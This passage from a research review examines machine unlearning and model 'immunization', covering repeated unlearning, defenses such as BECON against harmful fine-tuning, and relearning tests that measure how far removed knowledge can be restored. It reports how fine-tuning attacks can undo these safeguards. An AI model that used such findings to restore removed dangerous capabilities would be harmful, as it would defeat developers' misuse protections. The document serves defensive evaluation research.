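### Repeated unlearning

Unlearning can also affect how well a model forgets later. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "plasticity" to mean the ability to keep forgetting as requests accumulate. It does not measure how well the model learns new tasks, which is the property Dohare and colleagues studied.

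They gave image classifiers a long series of unlearning requests with no new learning in between. Each request covered either a random 1% of the training images or one whole class. Their main results compare five unlearning methods on a 16-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

When the requests covered random images, accuracy on the last set to be forgotten was on average about 33.2% higher after a series of requests than when the same methods handled a single request. This shows that the methods became weaker as requests accumulated, although lower accuracy is not always the right goal for random images, since a network that had never seen them would still classify many correctly.

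Some forgotten classes also came back. SalUn, which retrains the most relevant weights on randomly relabeled images, at first removed each class successfully. Later in the series, the network again recognized most of the classes from about the 35th to the 60th request. Shi and colleagues define this failure as forgotten classes returning without renewed exposure to their data. However, their formal setup excludes only the current request's images from the retain data. If that data included images from earlier requests, the network could have simply relearned those classes.

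Their explanation is that many requests push the weights in a shared direction. Unlearning by gradient ascent moves the weights away from values that fit the forget data, and the gradient grows as they move farther. In a linear model with squared loss, each request multiplies the displacement along the shared direction by at least 1 + ρ, where ρ is a small positive number. With ρ = 0.05, 100 requests would multiply it by about 130.

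A model cannot keep working while its weights grow like this, so training must either stop pushing the weights in the shared direction, which weakens later forgetting, or push them back, which undoes earlier forgetting. The theorem proves that the weights grow, but not that either failure must follow. It assumes that the forget data outweigh the retain data in the shared direction, and the version for neural networks assumes that the networks behave almost linearly during unlearning.

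The measurements are consistent with this theory but do not prove it. As later requests became less effective, the weight changes became smaller and a smaller share of each change lay along the shared direction. But Shi and colleagues estimated that direction from the weight changes themselves, so the large early changes would have influenced it most. Later changes could therefore appear less aligned with it even if the theory were wrong.

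Random labeling may also explain the returning classes more simply. The returns were most obvious with SalUn and a related method, both of which give random labels to the images they remove. Some of those labels could be classes removed earlier, which would train the network to give those answers again. A third method, MUNBa, also showed some returns, so random labels may not be the whole explanation.

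The failures were less consistent in a second test, which used a 110-layer network and CIFAR-100. Only five of the ten combinations of method and request type showed either failure. In the other five, the method damaged the network's general accuracy or barely worked even on a single request.

Shi and colleagues present their work as a foundation for studying language models, but they did not test any. The mechanism might apply to language models, because Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changes a few dominant directions, which different unlearning requests could share. But removing a class from a classifier can mostly mean suppressing one output, while a language model's capability affects many outputs in many contexts. The theorem also does not cover ablation, because zeroing a weight does not move it up a loss gradient.

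The shrinking weight changes suggest that repeated unlearning makes a network harder to change. If so, the network may also relearn forgotten material slowly. Researchers could check this by training it on a new task after the last unlearning request.

### Slow learning as a deliberate defense

For a developer trying to prevent misuse, slow learning may be useful in itself. It may not matter whether dangerous knowledge is still in the weights if restoring it costs more than an attacker can afford. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out conditions for such a defense:

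- Resistance means that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability means that the model keeps its performance on harmless tasks.
- Generalization means that the defense also works against harmful data that the developer did not use.
- Trainability means that the model can still learn harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps.

The first three are requirements, but trainability is optional because a model that learns nothing would be protected from harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* still recommends trainability. If people could not fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, many would have a good reason to look for ways around the defense.

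A general slowdown also offers limited protection. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training after a broad class of these defenses, including their own, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. They see more value in slowing accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around the defense.

A selective defense has to change how the model responds to harmful data in particular. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposes making the loss on such data badly conditioned, meaning it curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. By a standard result, each step of gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss multiplies the squared distance to the best weights by at most 1 − 1/κ. After 100 steps, at most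 37% of the squared distance remains if κ is 100, but as much as 99% may remain if κ is 10,000.

This guarantee is only an upper limit on what remains. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that training can still be fast with a high κ if the gradients are large. Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the loss on harmful data around the released weights. A small step of length r in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss by about

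r · ‖∇L_harmful‖

where ‖∇L_harmful‖ is the length of the gradient. BECON penalizes this decrease during training, which makes the harmful gradients smaller.

In one test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Without a defense, the model then gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious requests. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, and flattening the loss alone reduced it to 10.4%. Doing both reduced it to 3.7%, with most of the reduction coming from flattening.

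BECON did not prevent most harmless learning. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the protected model scored 93.5% on sentiment classification and 88.5% on news, while the unprotected model scored 93.9% and 84.1%. The protected model did worse on mathematics, scoring 16.0% compared with 18.2%, and lost about four points on two tests of general ability before any fine-tuning. The defense is therefore fairly selective, but these final scores do not show whether harmless learning took longer.

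BECON's protection weakened as the attack became stronger. When the researchers trained the model only on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers was 1.0% after five epochs, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased the five-epoch figure to 34.3%. A relearning test at a single learning rate could therefore make such a defense look much stronger than it is. BECON may also protect less well against harmful data unlike the examples used to train it.

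Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON to NPO to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. After unlearning, the model answered 26% of the test questions correctly with or without BECON. Three epochs of relearning raised the score to 51% with NPO alone but left it at 26% with BECON. With 60 relearning examples, the score was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

BECON is designed to make the gradients on such data small, so slow relearning does not show that it removed any more of the knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar result, in which models treated with its method, LOCUS, relearned more slowly than others that started from about the same accuracy. The paper describes this as delayed recovery rather than deletion.

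It is also uncertain how selective BECON was in Zephyr-7B. The tests of harmless learning used Llama-2-7B, which BECON had protected against harmful requests in general, not against relearning biology. Harmless biology probably produces gradients similar to those of the forgotten material, so a selective defense is most likely to block legitimate learning in that subject. Fine-tuning the protected Zephyr-7B on harmless biology and on an unrelated subject would show how far the slowdown extends.

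## How to test whether freed capacity brings a capability back

Existing studies each lack a control needed to test the effect of freed capacity. Miao and Dobs compared units disabled once with units disabled throughout retraining, but reported only final accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared the speed of relearning with a never-trained baseline, but did not ablate anything. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the emptied units almost certainly could not learn.

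The proposed experiment below combines these controls. It would measure whether a removed capability returns faster when the emptied units can learn again, and whether a new skill benefits equally.

### The proposed design

When relearning starts, the emptied units are in one of three states:

- Masked: the units stay at zero throughout, so any recovery must come from other weights.
- Zeroed but trainable: the incoming weights and biases start at zero, while the outgoing weights have their old values.
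- Reset: the incoming weights start at new random values and the outgoing weights at zero.

A fully zeroed unit usually cannot learn even if its weights are trainable, while a unit that loses only its outgoing weights keeps its old feature. Zeroing the incoming weights of a GELU unit avoids both problems, although the old outgoing weights may still help the capability return. The experimenter should also check that the units change during training, because zeros persisted under most unlearning algorithms in Xiao and colleagues' pruned networks.

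*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a practical way to do the reset. It ranks units by a criticality score and selects them until they contain 30% of the network's parameters. It then draws their new weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, and trains only those weights on retain data. That last step would spoil a test of freed capacity, because the retained skills would fill the units before relearning began. The proposed experiment therefore repairs the model first:

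1. Train a model, find the units that the capability depends on, and zero them.
2. Hold those units at zero while training the model on retain data until its other skills recover.
3. Copy the model and put the emptied units of each copy into one of the three states.
4. Train each copy on either the removed capability or a new skill.

The emptied units at first contribute nothing to the output in all three states, so the copies start with identical outputs. Differences in retained performance therefore cannot explain differences in how fast the copies learn.

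The test should also include models that never trained on the capability. These go through the same ablation and repair as the models that once had it, with the same number of units emptied in each layer.

The new skill should be about as hard to learn as the removed capability. Swapping their roles in a second group of models cancels any remaining difference in difficulty. For example, one group could learn Korean first and Thai later as the new skill, while another group does the reverse. A third group would learn neither language at first.

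Finally, the experimenter empties an equal number of randomly chosen units in the same layers of every model. In another set of copies, the experimenter resets the random units and keeps the old units masked. If these copies relearn just as quickly, the position of the empty units does not matter. Emptying both groups in every model also avoids the problem in Lo and colleagues' random control, where the two ablations did very different amounts of damage.

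Each combination of seed (a separate random start) and learning rate needs 24 fine-tuning runs, to cover three histories, two later tasks and four versions of the emptied units. Five seeds and four learning rates bring the total to 480 runs, but these need only 15 original models. This should be feasible with small language models.

### Matched histories in an existing study

The closest existing design concerns single facts. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium" and a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each fact had one of three histories:

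- Learned: the model trained on the correct statement.
- Control: the model saw Myrorak and zoridium in separate statements, but never together.
- Wrong: the model trained on a different element for Myrorak.

Zhou rotated the facts so that each had every history in at least one run. The models then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the original facts, and then relearned those facts one at a time.

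Learned facts came back faster. Over the first 16 updates, the odds of the correct answer grew by a factor that was, on average, about 1.19 times the factor for control facts. Earlier training on a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice at answering the same question does not seem to explain the result, though the wrong answer may have cancelled some of the benefit of that practice.

The saving was small in absolute terms. Learned facts needed about 0.69 fewer updates than control facts to reach a probability of 0.9, while completely new facts needed about four updates. The learned facts also started with somewhat higher probabilities, because the model had not fully forgotten them. The saving remained when Zhou adjusted for this in two ways, but both adjustments depend on having enough facts with similar starting probabilities.

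A test of freed capacity could use the same kind of control, although Zhou did not ablate any units. If the removed capability is multiplication, for instance, the models never trained to multiply should still have seen the digits and the multiplication sign. Otherwise, some of the apparent savings might come from familiarity with the symbols.

### Measuring savings

Let T be the number of training tokens a model needs to reach a fixed score. Savings compare a never-trained model with one that has lost the capability:

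savings = ln(T_never / T_removed)

Savings of 0 mean the earlier training gives no head start. Savings of ln 2, or about 0.69, mean the model needs half as many tokens as the never-trained one. Because savings are measured on a logarithmic scale, needing twice as many tokens gives the same value with a minus sign, −ln 2.

Savings calculated from the *Beyond Data Filtering* token counts given earlier depend on the choice of baseline. With the strictly filtered model as the never-trained baseline and counts in millions, savings are ln(92/13) = 1.96 for RMU and ln(92/92) = 0 for SGTM. With the weakly filtered model, they are ln(85/13) = 1.88 and ln(85/92) = −0.08. RMU clearly left a head start on either baseline, but whether SGTM's savings are zero or negative depends on a difference of only 25 training steps. For comparison, the speech models that relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps had savings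 of 0.15.

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a related measure called the Anamnesis Index. The index is the time the unlearned model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy, divided by the time needed by a model retrained without the forget data. If both measures use the same target and units, savings are the negative logarithm of the index.

### Measuring the pull of freed capacity

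Savings alone do not show whether the emptied units helped. For that, the experimenter compares the masked and reset copies on both tasks:

pull = ln(T_masked / T_reset) for the removed capability − ln(T_masked / T_reset) for the new skill

The first term measures how much the reset units speed up the return of the old capability. Subtracting the second term removes their benefit to learning in general. The table shows an invented example.

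| Task | Tokens with units masked | Tokens with units reset | ln(T_masked / T_reset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed capability | 40 million | 20 million | 0.69 |
| New skill | 60 million | 30 million | 0.69 |

The reset units halve the training needed for both tasks, so the pull is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 and the gain in plasticity is general. The removed capability returns sooner than the new skill is learned, but it also does so when the units are masked.

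Now suppose the reset copy needs only 10 million tokens to regain the removed capability. The first term becomes ln 4 and the pull is ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2, which means the emptied units help the old capability twice as much as they help the new skill.

The never-trained models provide a second way to calculate the pull. Suppose they need 60 million tokens to learn the same capability with the units masked and 30 million with the units reset. In the first example, the reset does not change savings, because ln(60/40) with masked units and ln(30/20) with reset ones both equal 0.41. In the second, savings rise from 0.41 with masked units to ln(30/10) = 1.10 with reset ones, which is again an increase of ln 2.

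The two calculations can disagree. If the removed capability needs more units than the new skill, resetting units could help the removed capability more, even in a model that never had it. The comparison with the new skill would then give a positive pull, but savings would not rise. A pull that comes from the model's history should appear in both calculations.

### Negative savings

A model can relearn a capability more slowly than a new network learns it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with rules at four levels, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules but could still interpret them for much longer.

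Luo and colleagues retrained these models on the full language and compared them with a randomly initialized network. In models whose internal representations had not yet faded, rules at the upper three levels returned faster than the new network learned them. Rules at the lowest level always returned more slowly. A new network learns those rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned models first had to undo the suppression. After the longest fine-tuning, only rules at the top level still returned faster than the new network learned them.

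Savings of zero or less therefore do not prove that all the knowledge is gone. The comparison also mixes any remaining knowledge of the deleted rules with the fine-tuned models' knowledge of the rules that stayed in use, because the new network had to learn the whole language. A baseline trained only on the rules that stayed in use would isolate the savings for the deleted ones. The relearning results also come from a single seed.

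The study also matters for the repair step, because training on data that merely leave out a capability can suppress it and eventually erode its representations. In the study, the time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to the loss of representations was inversely proportional to its square. Every model in the proposed experiment should therefore have the same repair, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

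Whether an unlearned model recovers more or less than the baseline can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) measured how often image generators produced a forgotten class after 50 relearning updates. Every unlearned model recovered less than a model retrained without that class on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. The face results suggest leftover knowledge, while the digit results probably reflect suppression or a general difficulty in learning.

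### Testing on held-out facts

The training data in a relearning test can teach the model the capability again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* avoids this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest. If the facts are independent, those used for retraining do not reveal the answers to the others, so correct answers must come from knowledge still in the weights.

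The paper defines complete removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as the year in which the World Health Organization began, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. This means that nobody could learn anything about the answer by examining the weights. Retraining on other facts is a practical way to look for such information, although a failed attempt does not prove that none is left.

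In the main tests, the researchers retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They considered only unlearning that had lowered accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They measured recovery as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method they tested.

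This ratio overstates recovery when a model can guess. If the original model scores 75% on four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of one third. Subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies would correct this. The researchers also found signs that facts added by later fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. In the proposed experiment, the model should therefore learn the capability during its original training.

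*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower recovery. The study used 100 questions about five events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are specific names, dates and places, which are hard to guess. The paper's method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" while keeping its predictions on retain data close to the original model's.

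Singh and colleagues count a fact as remembered if the model correctly answers any of several paraphrases of the question, with or without other questions and answers in the prompt. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 76% before unlearning and 0% afterward. They then retrained it on the questions about two of the events and tested it on the other three.

| Relearning steps | Held-out facts recovered |
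|---|---|
| 200 | 3 of 60 |
| 600 | 8 of 60 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 60 |

If the original model knew 76% of these 60 facts, it knew about 46, so the longest retraining recovered about a fifth of them.

They also trained the model on the Salem questions alone. After 1,000 steps on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions, it correctly answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 held-out questions, respectively. These samples are so small that a result of 1 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

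The low recovery is encouraging, but it does not show that JensUn erased the facts. A model that had become hard to train could also show low recovery. Singh and colleagues did not compare these models with one that had never been trained on the facts, and they do not report how well these models learned an unrelated subject.

Held-out facts, meaning those left out of retraining, would be useful in the freed-capacity experiment because empty units contain no answers. If these facts return while the old units are masked, the surviving weights must still contain them. If they return only after the units are reset, the new units probably helped connect surviving knowledge to the output. A never-trained model should do no better than guessing in both cases. The method is less suitable for skills such as arithmetic, where practice on some problems helps with others.

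### Checklist for a relearning test

Several precautions apply to any relearning test, whether or not it involves ablation:

- Try several learning rates for each version of the model and use the fastest recovery. Masked and reset networks may learn best at different rates. Li and colleagues similarly report the highest recovery over the learning rates and training lengths they tried.
- Match performance on retained skills before relearning starts. In Plantinga and colleagues' study, models with and without early exposure to another language ended their main training at 93.6% and 93.7% accuracy. By contrast, one of Zhou's attempts to cause deeper forgetting made the histories look alike only because the model had stopped working, and Zhou excluded it.
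- Set the target score in advance, using separate data, and measure often enough to see when each model reaches it. Plantinga and colleagues measured every 100 steps and interpolated between measurements. Zhou's new facts typically reached the target between the second and fourth updates, with no measurement in between, so those times are less exact.
- Include models that never reach the target, and record that they need more than the maximum number of tokens. Leaving them out would make the slowest condition look faster.
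- Start every copy with a new optimizer and the same order of examples.
- Count the tokens of the tested task separately from any others. For example, Lee and colleagues mixed English text with the arithmetic problems in their relearning data.
- Train several seeds, and measure how much models with the same history differ before deciding what counts as no effect.

Zhou's study illustrates the last point. Zhou planned to treat two histories as equivalent if a measure of the difference between their answers was below 0.03. But models with the same history and different seeds differed by at least 0.040 on average, so even they would have failed the test.

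Seed variation also limits how small a pull the experiment can detect. Suppose T varies by about 10% between seeds, so each ln T has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The pull combines four such values. If their errors are independent, the pull from one seed has a standard deviation of √4 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the average over five seeds has a standard error of 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.09. A pull of 0.69 would be easy to detect with five seeds, but a pull of 0.18, which corresponds to a 20% difference, would be only about twice the standard error. Copies of the same original model should share some of their variation, which would make the estimate more precise.

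### Training on ordinary data only

Another run should exclude data for the removed capability, to test whether the capability returns unintentionally. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after two unlearning methods.

Singh and colleagues found that recovery differed greatly between unlearning methods. They fine-tuned unlearned models on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five events. Recall of the forgotten facts rose from 2% to 51% in the model unlearned with gradient difference, but only from 0% to 3% in the one unlearned with JensUn. Training on questions about related events, such as the eruption at Pompeii, raised recall in the JensUn model to 23%. After they doubled the unlearning steps to 400, the same training raised recall only to 3%.

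The longer unlearning may have removed more knowledge, but it may also have suppressed the knowledge more strongly. In Luo and colleagues' models, relearning became slower as fine-tuning continued, even while the representations of the deleted rules remained intact.

Scores near zero can also exaggerate recovery. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Llama model on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and its accuracy on forgotten facts about real people rose from 0% to 33%. The questions were multiple-choice, so 0% is worse than guessing, and some of the increase may be a return to guessing.

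In the freed-capacity experiment, the masked and reset copies would train on the same ordinary text for a fixed number of tokens, since some might never reach the target score. The never-trained models would do the same. If the removed capability improves more in the reset copies than in the masked ones, and the never-trained models show no such difference, the emptied units are helping it return without direct training on it.

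### Ablating the old units again

After relearning, the experimenter should zero the old units a second time, as Miao and Dobs did, to see whether the capability depends on them again. Zeroing the randomly chosen units that were reset in the other copies would show whether any dependence is specific to the old positions.

Running the same test on copies that learned the new skill also helps show what the old units now do. If zeroing them harms the new skill as much as the relearned capability, the units have become general-purpose capacity. If it harms only the relearned capability, they have probably returned to something like their old role.

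Reuse does not prove that the units made relearning faster, because the model might have relearned just as fast through other weights. Comparison with the masked copies would show whether it could. The units could also help early in training and become unnecessary later, so it is worth repeating the ablation on copies saved at several points during relearning.

### Which results would support which cause

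The table shows the pattern that each possible cause of fast regrowth would produce if it acted alone.

| Cause | Savings with old units masked | Effect of resetting the old units | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge left in other weights | Positive | Little effect on either task | About 0 |
| General gain in plasticity | About 0 | Both tasks become faster by the same factor | About 0 |
| Freed capacity that suits the removed capability | About 0 | The removed capability gains most | Positive |

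The reset copy may learn the new skill faster than the masked copy simply because it has more units to use. To show that ablation followed by a reset made the model generally more plastic than it was before, experimenters must also find that the reset copy learns the skill faster than an intact copy.

A positive pull should be larger for the old units than for the random ones. If resetting the two groups helps the removed capability equally, the capability benefits from extra units but not from those particular positions. A positive pull also doesn't show why the old positions help. The trained layers around them could be guiding the new units toward the old function. Swapping those layers with the corresponding ones from an untrained model, as in Plantinga and colleagues' splicing test, could show how much they contribute.

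More than one cause may act in the same model. In the second invented example, savings after the reset were 1.10. Of this, 0.41 was present with the emptied units masked, so it came from the surviving weights. The other 0.69 appeared only when the emptied units could learn again.
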